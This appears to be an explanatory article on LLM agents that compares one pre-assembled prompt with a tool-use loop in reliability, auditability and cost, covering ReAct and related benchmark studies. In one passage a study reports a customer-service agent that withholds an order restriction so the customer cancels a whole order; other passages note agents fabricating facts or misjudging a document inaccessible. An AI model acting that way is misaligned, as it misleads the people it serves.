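# One Assembled Prompt or a Tool-Use Loop: Reliability, Auditability and Cost in LLM Agents

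## One assembled prompt and the tool-use loop: how each works

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces text in reply. Many questions people ask it depend on data that was not in its training set, such as a company's latest accounts or the files of a software project. A developer can supply that data in two ways. In the first, code or a person gathers the data beforehand and puts it all into a single pre-assembled prompt, and the model answers directly from that. In the second, the developer gives the model tools, such as a search function or a file reader, and the model fetches the data over many calls before it answers. This is called a tool-use loop, and it is the core of what the industry calls an agent. The choice affects how often the answers are right, whether anyone can check afterwards what data they were based on, and how much they cost.

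### A single model call

Both approaches are built from calls to a model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how such a call works in OpenAI's coding agent. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, which are also the units providers bill by. The model then produces output tokens one at a time, and software turns them back into text. Each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account in one call, including both input and output.

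The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, its guide for developers building on Claude, describes the interface as stateless, so the developer sends the full conversation history with every request. The developer can also write some of the model's earlier replies, and the next call will treat them as part of the record. With a newer option, still in beta, Anthropic's servers store the conversation and the developer sends only the new messages, but the model still receives the history as input on every call.

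### The assembled prompt

Our example is the question "Did this company's operating margin fall last year, and why?", asked about Calder Pumps, an invented manufacturer. Operating margin is operating income divided by revenue. The evidence is in the company's 10-K, its annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Such reports are long. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) tested a Microsoft system on 84 filings that average 143 pages and about 117,000 tokens.

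An assembly step, which can be code, a search or a person's choice, determines how much of this goes into the prompt. One option is to send everything. In one test in *FinSAgent* (2026), a long-context model gets a full 10-K and no search. Another option is to send only the parts that usually matter. For a question about margins, these are the income statement and Item 7, where management discusses the year's results. The 1,300 Item 7 texts in *FinGREAT* (2026) have a median length of about 57,400 characters, or roughly 14,000 tokens at four characters per token. A prompt with Item 7 and the income statement would therefore be about 15,000 tokens, an eighth of an average filing.

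Published templates for such prompts are simple. *SECQUE* (2025), a benchmark of financial analysis questions, has one slot for the document and one for the question, and one of its templates adds an instruction to admit when the text gives no answer. *Fin-RATE* (2026) adds slots for the company, the year and the type of filing. For Calder the finished prompt might look like this:

```
Below are parts of a company's annual report, and a question.
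Answer only from this text and quote the lines you rely on.
If the text does not contain the answer, write "not found".

CALDER PUMPS, FISCAL 2025: INCOME STATEMENT ($ million)
                      2025     2024     2023
Revenue              2,500    2,400    2,300
Operating income       275      312      253

ITEM 7: MANAGEMENT'S DISCUSSION (about 14,000 tokens)
[...] Operating margin declined, reflecting higher steel costs
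and the actions described in Note 14. [...]

QUESTION: Did this company's operating margin fall last year,
and why?
```

The model answers in one pass that the margin fell from 13.0% to 11.0%, and that management blames steel costs and "the actions described in Note 14". It cannot identify those actions because the assembly step left Note 14 out. In the invented filing, the note records a $40 million charge for closing a plant, which accounts for 1.6 of the 2.0 percentage points. The answer therefore reports the fall correctly but gives little information about the cause.

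Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering*, advise prompt writers to include only the context on which the answer depends. This is sensible, but it requires knowing what the answer depends on before anyone has read the document. Sending the whole filing avoids this problem, but some filings are too long to fit. When Islam, Kannappan and colleagues put whole filings into prompts for *FinanceBench* in November 2023, they had to cut the longest ones to their first 95,000 to 100,000 tokens. They also found that GPT-4-Turbo answered 78% of the questions correctly when the filing came before the question, but 25% when the question came first. Two pre-assembled prompts with the same evidence can therefore be very different experimental conditions.

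### The tool-use loop

In a loop, the developer sends the question together with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model replies either with an answer or with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model never runs anything itself. Outside software, called the harness, runs the requested tool, adds the request and its result to the conversation, and calls the model again until it replies without a tool call. The harness can keep a full record of the run, called the trace, which contains the messages, tool calls, results and final answer.

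A loop also needs a limit on the number of rounds. The harness that Suresh and colleagues built allows 15 by default, then forces the model to answer from whatever it has. A loop must also limit the length of the conversation, which grows with every tool result. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user. Codex, OpenAI's agent, therefore replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set size. In the Microsoft system, once the history passes 128,000 tokens, the model writes down its reasoning so far and names the sources to keep, and the harness deletes the other tool results.

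Suppose the model has three tools like those of Suresh and colleagues: one searches a collection of documents, one finds a phrase within a document, and one opens a stretch of text. A run on the Calder question might go as follows, with illustrative token counts.

| Tool call | Purpose | Result | Tokens returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for "Calder Pumps annual report 2025" | Locate the filing | A reference number and a short preview | 1,000 |
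| 2. Find "operating income" in the filing | Work out the margins | Revenue and operating income for 2023 to 2025 | 1,000 |
| 3. Open Item 7 | Look for the cause | Steel costs and "the actions described in Note 14" | 11,000 |
| 4. Find "Note 14" | Follow the reference | Plant closure, charge of $40 million | 2,000 |

The four tool calls take five model calls, one for each tool call and a last one to write the answer. This time the model can report that the plant closure accounts for 1.6 points of the fall and steel costs for most or all of the rest.

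The loop did better here because it could retrieve Note 14, which was missing from the single prompt. Adding the note's 2,000 tokens to the prompt would remove the difference, so this example doesn't show that the loop is the better method. Comparisons of the two approaches need information parity, meaning that both arms could obtain the same evidence, and many published comparisons lack it. Nothing required the model to make the fourth call, either. If it had stopped after the third, it would have given the same thin answer as the single prompt at a higher cost.

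### ReAct

The usual reference point for such loops is a method from 2022. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, start from a general description of an agent. At step *t* the agent has a context

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

which lists every observation *o* and every action *a* so far. It picks its next action according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in that context. Ordinarily the actions come from a set A of things that affect the world outside the model, such as a search. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L is a thought. It has no effect on the outside world and brings back no observation. All it does is lengthen the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), where âₜ is the thought.

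In the Calder run, "Note 14 should explain these actions" would be a thought, the request to find Note 14 would be an action from A, and the text of the note would be an observation. The thought is useful because it adds a plan to the context, and the next action depends on the context.

Yao and colleagues did this with PaLM-540B, a Google model, without further training. They put hand-written examples of thoughts, actions and observations into the prompt, six for one benchmark and three for another, and the model continued in the same format. It had three deliberately crude tools. One returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, another returned the next sentence on that page containing a given string, and the third ended the run with an answer. Each run could take at most seven or five steps, depending on the benchmark.

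This design made it easy to compare ReAct with simpler variants by deleting parts of the examples. Without the thoughts, the model only acts. Without the actions and observations, it only writes out its reasoning before answering, which is called chain of thought. Without any of the three, it answers directly. ReAct had mixed results against these variants (see the next section).

### From examples in the prompt to training

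*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes ReAct as combining two existing lines of work. One began with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection for passages and puts them into the prompt before the model answers, and continued with WebGPT, a model that browsed the web for evidence. The other was chain-of-thought prompting. Both chain-of-thought prompting and ReAct relied only on the contents of the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. This was flexible, but the long prompts were slow and expensive, and long runs broke down easily.

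Researchers then began training models to call tools. Toolformer taught a model to insert calls to outside programs into its own training text, and ToolLLM extended such training to thousands of real programming interfaces. According to an older edition of *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for developers, the company introduced built-in tool calling on 13 June 2023 and had not trained earlier models for it. Since 2024, researchers have shifted their focus to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries sequences of calls and is rewarded for those that lead to good results. Search-R1 applied this method to search, and ReTool applied it to deciding whether a tool is necessary.

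Developers today rarely write ReAct examples, because the pattern is now built into the product. OpenAI's current guide, *Function calling*, explains that OpenAI's software inserts the tool descriptions into the prompt in a syntax the model was trained on. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with certain standard tools, so it recommends these over home-made equivalents. The log that Bolin prints from Codex shows a reasoning item, then a tool call, then the tool's output, which are ReAct's thought, action and observation under other names. Yao and colleagues could read every thought in full, but a developer reading the Codex log sees only a summary of the reasoning. The rest is in an encrypted block that the harness passes back to OpenAI with the next call.

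### Who decides what the model reads

"One prompt" and "loop" are the two ends of a range. A system's place on that range depends on who decides what the model reads, and when, much more than on how many model calls it makes.

| Design | Who decides what the model reads | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed selection in one prompt | The developer, for example by a rule that always takes the income statement and Item 7 | Before the question arrives |
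| RAG with one search | Search software, which ranks passages against the question | After the question arrives, before the model reads anything |
| Static workflow | The developer, who fixes the sequence of model and tool calls in code | Before the question arrives, though later steps can use earlier results |
| Open loop | The model, within the tools it has | During the run, after each result |

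RAG with one search is a pre-assembled prompt that is assembled by searching. Suresh and colleagues object that the system selects what to retrieve before any substantive reasoning begins. If the search ranks Note 14 too low, the prompt omits it and the model has no indication that it exists.

Static workflows are easy to mistake for agents because they can involve many model calls. For the Calder question, a workflow might use one call to extract the margins and code to compare them. If the margin fell, the code would pass Item 7 and every note to a second call for an explanation. This workflow would find the plant closure, but no model would have chosen the next step at any point. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, reports that Anthropic distinguishes workflows from agents in the same way. Macedo also describes a newer use of "loop" among programmers, for a reusable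 specification that sets when an agent starts, how it checks its work and when it stops. That specification is a layer on top of the tool-use loop described here.

Even in an open loop, the model doesn't control everything. It writes the search query, but search software ranks the results, and OpenAI's interface lets a developer force a call to a particular tool or forbid tools. Many systems in use combine fixed steps with ones the model chooses.

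### Reliability, auditability and cost

Accuracy, the share of questions that a system answers correctly, is the first measure of reliability, but it doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from an admission of ignorance. Islam and colleagues counted the two separately. With one search index over all the filings, GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 each answered 19% of 150 questions correctly. Llama 2 answered 70% incorrectly and declined 11%, while GPT-4-Turbo answered 13% incorrectly and declined 68%. An analyst who relied on Llama 2 would therefore have been misled about five times as often.

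A confident error is a wrong answer given without any sign of doubt. In the Calder filing, the most likely one would come from reading the wrong column. The margin in 2023 was also 11.0%, so a model that mistook 2023 for the previous year would report that the margin had held steady. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) gives an example of a similar error surviving a check. A model is asked which of two companies had the larger operating margin in 2023, and it uses the 2022 figure for one of them. It then reviews its own draft and approves it because both numbers appear in the filings. The model still names the right company, so a grader who looked only at the name would have missed the error.

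Reliability also includes agreement between repeated runs. A system with 80% accuracy may answer the same 80% of questions correctly every time, or it may answer each question correctly in 80% of runs. A user can learn which questions to avoid in the first case, but in the second every answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. Because models sample their output, the same prompt can produce different answers. In a loop, a different first search can also change the evidence available in later steps.

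An answer is auditable if an outsider can establish what evidence it rested on. With a pre-assembled prompt, the outsider needs the prompt and, to know why it contained those passages, some record of the assembly step. With a loop, the outsider needs the trace. *Show Your Work* (2026) automates part of this check. Its benchmark requires a word-for-word quotation with every answer about a filing and grades the answer against the tagged figures that companies include in their filings. When the pages lack the item, the correct reply is "not found". A matching quotation proves that the words are in the filing, but not that the model used them to reach its answer.

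Cost means money, tokens and time, and one can fall while another doesn't. Prompt caching, which reuses opening text the provider has already processed, lowers the price of text that a loop sends repeatedly, but not the number of tokens. Tool descriptions count as billable input even if the model never uses the tools. Each tool call also adds at least one more exchange with the model, and Anthropic warns that for light tasks this overhead can exceed the work itself. On questions about company filings, Suresh and colleagues counted an average of 114,800 tokens per question for their loop, almost exactly the length of an average filing in their collection, and 14,700 for a single search.

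## What the original ReAct experiments tested, and what later tests found

In 2022, Yao and colleagues tested ReAct with PaLM-540B on four benchmarks. Two are based on Wikipedia. HotpotQA consists of questions that require information from two or more passages, and in FEVER the model must label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. The other two are interactive. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, with tasks such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. WebShop is a mock online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the model must buy one that matches an instruction.

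### Questions about Wikipedia

On HotpotQA and FEVER, the model received only the question or claim, with no supporting passages. When it answered directly or wrote out a chain of thought, it had to rely on what it had learned in training. With actions only, or with ReAct, it could search Wikipedia. The methods therefore had access to different information, and none used a pre-assembled prompt containing the evidence.

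Another arm sampled 21 chains of thought and took the most common answer. Two others combined this vote with ReAct. One started with ReAct and used the vote if ReAct reached its step limit without an answer. The other started with the vote and switched to ReAct if the most common answer came up in fewer than half of the samples.

| Arm | Wikipedia access | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
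|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | No | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Vote over 21 chains of thought | No | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions only | Yes | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | Yes | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then vote | Yes | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote, then ReAct | Yes | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct scored higher than prompting with actions alone on both benchmarks, so the written thoughts helped the model use its tools. It scored 4.6 points higher than chain of thought on FEVER. On HotpotQA it scored 2.0 points lower than chain of thought and also lower than answering directly, so the model did slightly worse with Wikipedia than from memory. The crude search tool was probably part of the reason.

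The combinations did best. They could use far more computation than a single ReAct run, but they matched the 21-sample vote with only 3 to 5 samples, so some of the gain came from switching rather than from extra sampling. Systems trained for the two benchmarks had reached 67.5% and 89.5%, well above all these scores.

### Invented facts and failed searches

To find out why ReAct scored lower than chain of thought on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues read 200 runs, 50 with correct answers and 50 with wrong ones from each method.

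| Finding | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| *Among correct answers* | | |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 6% | 14% |
| *Among wrong answers* | | |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
| Search found nothing useful | 23% | not applicable |
| Answer right, but worded differently from the reference | 29% | 28% |

Until then, most researchers had studied reasoning and acting separately, and this was the first clear account of each approach's drawbacks. A model that reasons without tools cannot check facts, and in this sample it often made them up. In the Calder example, this would mean inventing the contents of Note 14. A model in a loop can look facts up, but it depends on the search, and it reasoned less well when it had to alternate thoughts with actions. One common error, specific to ReAct, was that the model repeated the same thought and action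 until it ran out of steps.

The two kinds of failure also differ in how easy they are to spot, because an invented fact produces a confident error, whereas an empty search result or a repeated action is visible in the trace. Even some correct answers would fail an audit, because the model had invented their support. This happened in 14% of runs in one group and 6% in the other, but with 50 runs in each group, that is a difference of only four runs (seven versus three).

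The 56% also doesn't apply to pre-assembled prompts, because the chain-of-thought arm had no documents. A prompt containing the right passages would have removed much of the need to invent facts. Some of the reference answers were also out of date. ReAct looked up the current size of a hotel that had grown since the benchmark was written, and the grading counted its answer as wrong.

### The household game and the shop

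ALFWorld and WebShop tasks require actions, so the main comparison on them was between ReAct and a version with actions only. Thoughts were sparser than in the question-answering prompts, and the model determined when they appeared.

The gains were much larger on ALFWorld and WebShop than on the Wikipedia questions. On 134 ALFWorld games, the best of six ReAct prompts succeeded in 71% and the best actions-only prompt in 45%. Without thoughts, the model tended to lose track of which part of a household task it had finished. The content of the thoughts seemed to matter too. When Yao and colleagues limited them to restating the goal and the current subgoal, the best score fell to 53%. On 500 WebShop instructions, ReAct bought a fully suitable product in 40.0% of cases, compared with 30.1% for actions only and 59.6% for human experts.

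The six ReAct prompts differed only in which two of three worked examples they contained and in what order, yet their success rates ranged from 48% to 71%.

### The challenge to ReAct prompting

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, took up this sensitivity. They kept the ALFWorld games and changed only the worked examples. Some changes concerned the thoughts: the researchers gathered them all at the start, or replaced them with a placebo such as an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step. Others made the examples less similar to the task, by using synonyms for objects and places or by showing a different type of household task. The peer-reviewed version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added an actions-only arm. Its success rates, in percent,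 were:

| Worked examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

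In the last row, every model failed almost completely when both examples came from the wrong task type, even though ALFWorld's task types share up to 80% of their actions. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the task was to put two objects somewhere and its examples showed how to put only one. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were largely copying the nearest example, and that similarity between example and task explains ReAct's performance.

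The evidence for this dependence on examples is strong, but the weakness applies to prompting with worked examples in general, not just to ReAct. Even with all the thoughts at the start, GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 46.6% to 10.4% when both examples came from another task type.

The table gives less support to a second conclusion, that the content of the thoughts hardly matters. ReAct beat actions-only prompting with GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude 3 Opus, but both models scored below actions-only prompting when given placebo thoughts. With the other two models, ReAct itself scored below actions-only prompting. The results are better described as a split between models, though a rough one, because GPT-4 and Claude played only 60 games per condition and Claude's advantage with ReAct over actions-only prompting was only eight games.

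The test partly measured the ability to copy a format. GPT-4o scored zero in every arm, including the actions-only one, because it added explanations that the game software couldn't parse. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a more tolerant parser for it, so that all models faced the same conditions. They also repeated the test on WebShop, but every score was below 10%, too low to distinguish the arms.

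This may apply less to current agents. Models trained on tool use no longer need worked examples to learn the format, so an example of the wrong type can't mislead them in the same way. Neither version of the study tested trained tool calling, but Yao and colleagues had already found signs that training would affect how ReAct compares with other methods. With smaller PaLM models of 8 and 62 billion parameters, prompted ReAct was the worst of four methods on HotpotQA. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct was the best, and the fine-tuned 8-billion model using it beat all four prompting methods on the 62-billion model.

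ReAct also remains a respectable baseline for household tasks. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2026), it completed 45% of tasks, while two systems with explicit planners completed 32% and 33%. The systems differed in their whole planning method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of ReAct's thoughts.

### Which additions to ReAct pay for themselves

If one ReAct run is unreliable, a developer can use more tokens to repeat or check it. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) measured the effect of doing so. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash with its built-in thinking switched off, and its Wikipedia tools were close copies of those in the original 2022 experiments. Simhadri ran each method with three random seeds on 500 HotpotQA questions, 500 FEVER claims and 1,015 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. For the GSM8K problems,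 the agent's only tool was a calculator.

Four additions competed with a single ReAct run:

- **Revision:** a further call checks the finished trace and may rewrite the answer, without new tool calls.
- **Voting:** the agent runs three times and the most common answer wins.
- **Synthesis:** the agent runs three times, and another call reads all three traces and writes the answer.
- **Reflexion:** the agent runs up to seven times, with a critique of each failed run guiding the next.

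The table gives accuracy, with token use in brackets. ReAct's token use is the average per task, and the rest are multiples of that average.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ReAct run | 38.3% (9,162) | 62.2% (3,508) | 75.7% (3,720) |
| Revision | 39.2% (1.35×) | 63.7% (1.71×) | 85.9% (1.28×) |
| Voting | 44.4% (3.04×) | 63.3% (3.07×) | 79.2% (3.07×) |
| Synthesis | 42.8% (3.86×) | 66.7% (4.29×) | 87.7% (3.75×) |
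| Reflexion | 46.0% (5.08×) | 78.4% (5.34×) | 84.7% (1.53×) |

In the Reflexion tests, the harness compared each answer with the reference answer and stopped as soon as the two agreed. A deployed system could not do this because it would have no reference answer, so Reflexion would cost more and get fewer questions right in real use, as Simhadri acknowledges.

Of the other additions, only revision on GSM8K clearly improved accuracy enough to justify the extra tokens. It gained 10.2 points for 28% more tokens, or about 10,000 extra tokens per additional correct answer. On HotpotQA, revision gained 0.9 points, less than the variation between seeds, and used about 360,000 extra tokens per additional correct answer. Simhadri's explanation is that revision can correct an arithmetic error in the trace but can't supply a page the agent never found. On this account, repeated runs often retrieve the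 same evidence and make the same mistake. The voting results fit this explanation less well, because voting tripled token use on both benchmarks but gained 6.1 points on HotpotQA and only 3.5 on GSM8K.

Simhadri also estimated how each method would perform with equal token budgets, and found that a single ReAct run did best when tokens were scarce. The estimate came from finished runs in which no agent had to work within a budget. For each method, it counted questions in order of token use, starting with the lowest, until the budget ran out, so the methods were compared on different sets of questions, with easy ones first. Another reason to doubt the smaller FEVER differences is that a log from one seed shows revision getting 381 of 500 claims right (76%), which is too high to fit the reported three-seed average of 63.7% and its spread.

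*Efficient Agents* (2025) likewise found that running an agent several times and choosing the best result brought small gains at disproportionate cost. Allowing more ReAct steps helped up to a point, after which it only raised the cost.

Every arm of Simhadri's study used the tool-use loop, so it cannot show whether a loop beats a single prompt. It does qualify the earlier failure analysis, in which Yao and colleagues found no invented facts among ReAct's wrong answers. Simhadri read a sample of failed HotpotQA runs and found that some agents fabricated facts that no search had returned, while others kept repeating searches without getting closer to an answer. On FEVER, agents usually failed because they stopped before gathering enough evidence.

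### Reasoning between tool calls in newer models

Unlike PaLM, many current models are trained to reason before they act. Researchers therefore now ask whether a model should keep its earlier reasoning, whether an extra thinking step helps, and how often the model should plan.

The evidence fairly consistently favors keeping earlier reasoning. *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, a 2026 report on models trained to alternate reasoning with tool calls, describes a test that deleted the reasoning from earlier turns before each new call. Performance fell across agent benchmarks, most of all in deep search and software engineering, though part of the loss may have come from giving the model a kind of history it had not seen in training. *DeepTool* (2026) found that keeping the reasoning gave better results on all seven benchmarks than passing on only the tool results.

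Adding a thinking step has had mixed results. One method is a "think" tool, which fetches nothing but gives the model a place to write private notes. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), removing such a tool from a puzzle-solving agent lowered its success rate from 57.50% to 51.75% and its cost by 32%. In *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), Li, Oh and colleagues forced five models to use a think tool before every step of simulated customer service. Success fell in 10 of 15 comparisons across three scenarios. GPT-5 dropped from 74.8% to 69.6% on retail tasks and from 50.7% to 42.0% on airline tasks, though it improved on phone tasks. Consistency also fell, with GPT-4.1's chance of completing the same retail task twice in a row dropping from 63.5% to 52.5%.

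Li and colleagues attribute part of the harm to agents telling customers less. In one case, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order, but the system could cancel only whole orders. Without the think tool, GPT-4o explained this and the customer kept the order. With the tool, GPT-4o didn't mention the restriction, and the customer confirmed the cancellation. Prompting agents to disclose such information reduced the harm.

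Reasoning can also stop an agent from using its tools properly. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that did a calculation in its own reasoning, got it wrong and never called the code tool, although the version without explicit thinking did call it. Another agent decided that an online document was inaccessible before trying to open it. A third distorted a search query, while the version without explicit thinking found an answer with a plain one.

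The amount of reasoning matters too. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, picked the wrong function from a list in 30.5% of cases with no reasoning, 1.5% with 32 tokens of reasoning and 28.0% with 256. At 256 tokens it also invented functions in 18.0% of cases. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) found that two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, planned better but made precise movements less well when they reasoned before each move in a simulated environment. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) reports that agents which thought longer and called tools less often had a higher share of successful calls, over 70%. But these were also the strongest models, so the longer thinking may not have been the cause.

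Models can keep reasoning in their answers even when thinking is switched off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out visible reasoning in 99.9% of its open-ended answers with thinking disabled. The "no thinking" arm of a comparison may therefore include a lot of reasoning, which would make the effect of reasoning look smaller than it is.

*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) tested how often an agent should plan. Llama-3.3-70B wrote a plan before every action, at fixed intervals or never, in a maze-like search task and in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Planning at intervals beat both extremes. In the search task, the agent that planned at every step also backtracked the most. This result applies mainly to ReAct's question-answering prompts, which have a thought before every action, though the paper presents it as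 a result against ReAct in general. Yao and colleagues had already used thoughts at only some steps in ALFWorld and WebShop.

When told to plan only when necessary, the model tended to plan either always or never, but training taught it when to plan. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored slightly higher in Crafter than the 70-billion-parameter one without this training, and used 85% fewer tokens. When the training penalised planning tokens more heavily, the agent wrote fewer plans with little loss of performance. Paglieri and colleagues infer that some of the planning had moved into the model's weights, where a person can no longer read or correct it.

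## The arithmetic of cost and compounding error

The experiments in the previous section mostly compared one kind of loop with another. A few formulas can show when a loop should cost more or fail more often than a pre-assembled prompt, and which assumptions the result depends on. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.

### Input tokens

A pre-assembled prompt contains S tokens of instructions and D tokens of data, and the model receives both once. In a loop, the harness resends the whole history with every call. If each round adds k tokens (the model's tool call and its result), the first call sends S tokens, the second S + k, the third S + 2k, and so on. Over n calls, the input adds up to

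nS + k · n(n − 1)/2.

With S = 2,000, k = 1,500 and n = 10, the loop sends 20,000 + 67,500 = 87,500 tokens. A fully loaded prompt with the same instructions and 58,000 tokens of data uses 60,000. The prompt is cheaper, even though the loop adds only 13,500 tokens of new text.

This ranking depends on the number of calls. A loop that finished in eight calls would send 58,000 tokens, slightly fewer than the prompt, while one that took 20 would send 325,000. Resending the history makes input grow quadratically, so twice as many calls send up to four times as many tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the growth of input in coding agents as exponential.

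The ranking also depends on how well the assembly step can select relevant text. If it could pick the same 13,500 tokens in advance, the prompt would shrink to 15,500 tokens, and no loop that read the same text could send fewer. A loop can save input tokens only when the assembled prompt would contain a lot of text the task doesn't need.

### Prompt caching

Prompt caching makes repeated text cheaper, as long as a request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, write the cost of a run as

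C = p_in · (T_new + 1.25 · T_write + 0.1 · T_read) + p_out · T_out.

Here p_in and p_out are the prices of an input and an output token. T_write is the text the provider stores in the cache, T_read is the text it reuses, T_new is input outside the cache, and T_out is output. The multipliers are Anthropic's for a five-minute cache, and they fitted the study's bills better than the alternatives.

Caching makes loops much cheaper because each call begins with the text of the one before. Of the 87,500 tokens in the example, 15,500 are new and 72,000 are repeats. At 10% of the normal price, the repeats cost as much as 7,200 ordinary tokens, so the loop's total falls to 22,700. The surcharge for writing to the cache raises this to about 26,600, still less than half the cost of the assembled prompt. With caching, the loop stays cheaper up to 18 calls.

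The assembled prompt benefits even more from caching when many questions concern the same document. Once the provider has cached the 60,000 tokens, each further question costs the equivalent of 6,000 tokens plus the question itself.

| Billing assumption | Loop of 10 calls | Pre-assembled prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full price for everything | 87,500 | 60,000 |
| Repeated text at 10% | 22,700 | 60,000 |
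| Repeated text at 10%, cache writes at 125% | 26,600 | 60,000 |
| Repeated text at 10%, earlier questions used the same prompt text | 20,900 | 6,000 plus the question |

Writing a document to the cache on the first question costs about 75,000 token-equivalents. Including that cost, the prompt becomes cheaper overall than the loop from the fourth question onward, provided the questions arrive before the cache expires. Expiry takes between five minutes and 24 hours, depending on the provider (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Break the Cache*). If each question is about a different document, the loop is cheaper.

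The discount requires the opening text to match exactly, so putting a timestamp at the top of the prompt or changing the list of tools loses it. The document must come before the question, an order that also gave GPT-4-Turbo far better accuracy on company filings. Shortening the history, as Codex does in long runs, reduces later input but changes the text the provider had cached.

Lumer and colleagues measured how much caching saved on research tasks with web search, running 40 sessions per condition with each of four models. Caching cut costs by 41% to 80%, in line with the 70% in the worked example. Their instructions were 10,000 tokens long, and caching them alone saved about as much as caching the whole conversation. The uncached baseline was unfavorable because they put a unique identifier at the start of every prompt to prevent any reuse.

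### Output tokens and waiting time

Suppose an output token costs five times as much as an input token. In the loop, the model writes 200 tokens for each of nine tool calls and 500 for the answer, while with the assembled prompt it writes only the answer. Output then adds the equivalent of 11,500 input tokens to the loop's cost and 2,500 to the prompt's. With caching but no write surcharge, the totals are 34,200 for the loop and 62,500 for the prompt, so the loop is still cheaper. But if the model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning in every call, the totals rise to 84,200 and 67,500, and the prompt is cheaper. That gap would narrow if the model needed to reason for longer in its single call than in each call of the loop.

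A model can process input in parallel but has to write output one token at a time, so longer outputs add to the waiting time. If the model reads 10,000 tokens a second and writes 50, and each tool call takes one second, the prompt without reasoning takes 16 seconds. The cached loop costs about half as much but takes about 57 seconds, 46 of which are spent writing output.

Caching does little about this, since it speeds up only reading the prompt. Lumer and colleagues found that caching made the first token arrive 6% to 31% sooner with the best setting for each model, but one setting made GPT-4o 8.8% slower.

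### Why fewer tokens can cost more

Weinberger and Hozez, of the company PointFive, compared token savings with actual bills. They ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on 103 tasks from seven code repositories, using three Claude models. They ran each task in several sets of four, once without an add-on and once with each of three tools meant to reduce the text the model receives. The runs started from identical copies of the repository, in random order.

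Across 2,848 runs, cache writes made up 44.3% of the bill, cache reads 35.4%, output 10.4% and uncached input 1.3%. The formula could not account for the remaining 8.7%, part of which was probably hidden reasoning.

These bills also show that S = 2,000 is too low for a product like Claude Code. An average run read 117,000 tokens from the cache over about four and a half turns, or roughly 26,000 per turn. Most of these were the harness's instructions and tool descriptions, which accounted for 74.7% of the cost in a breakdown of 1,212 sessions, while tool results accounted for 3.3%. With S = 26,000, the loop in the example would cost 68,300 token-equivalents, more than the assembled prompt, even with repeated tokens billed at 10% of the normal rate. It would cost 44,900 if an earlier session had already cached the instructions.

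The most aggressive of the three tools, RTK-ML, removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool results, yet runs with it cost 6.8% more than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 11.3%). Success rates were similar, at 97.5% and 96.2%. Tool results made up only 3.3% of the bill, so cutting them by 38.4% could save only about 1.3%. With RTK-ML, the agent also made its first edit almost one turn later and repeated more searches, and every extra turn resends the history.

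*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites this result and treats the extra turns as its cause. Weinberger and Hozez themselves report only an association, and caution is warranted because 87 of the 100 tasks they examined individually had less than 0.1% of their tool output removed, so most of the compression took place in a few tasks.

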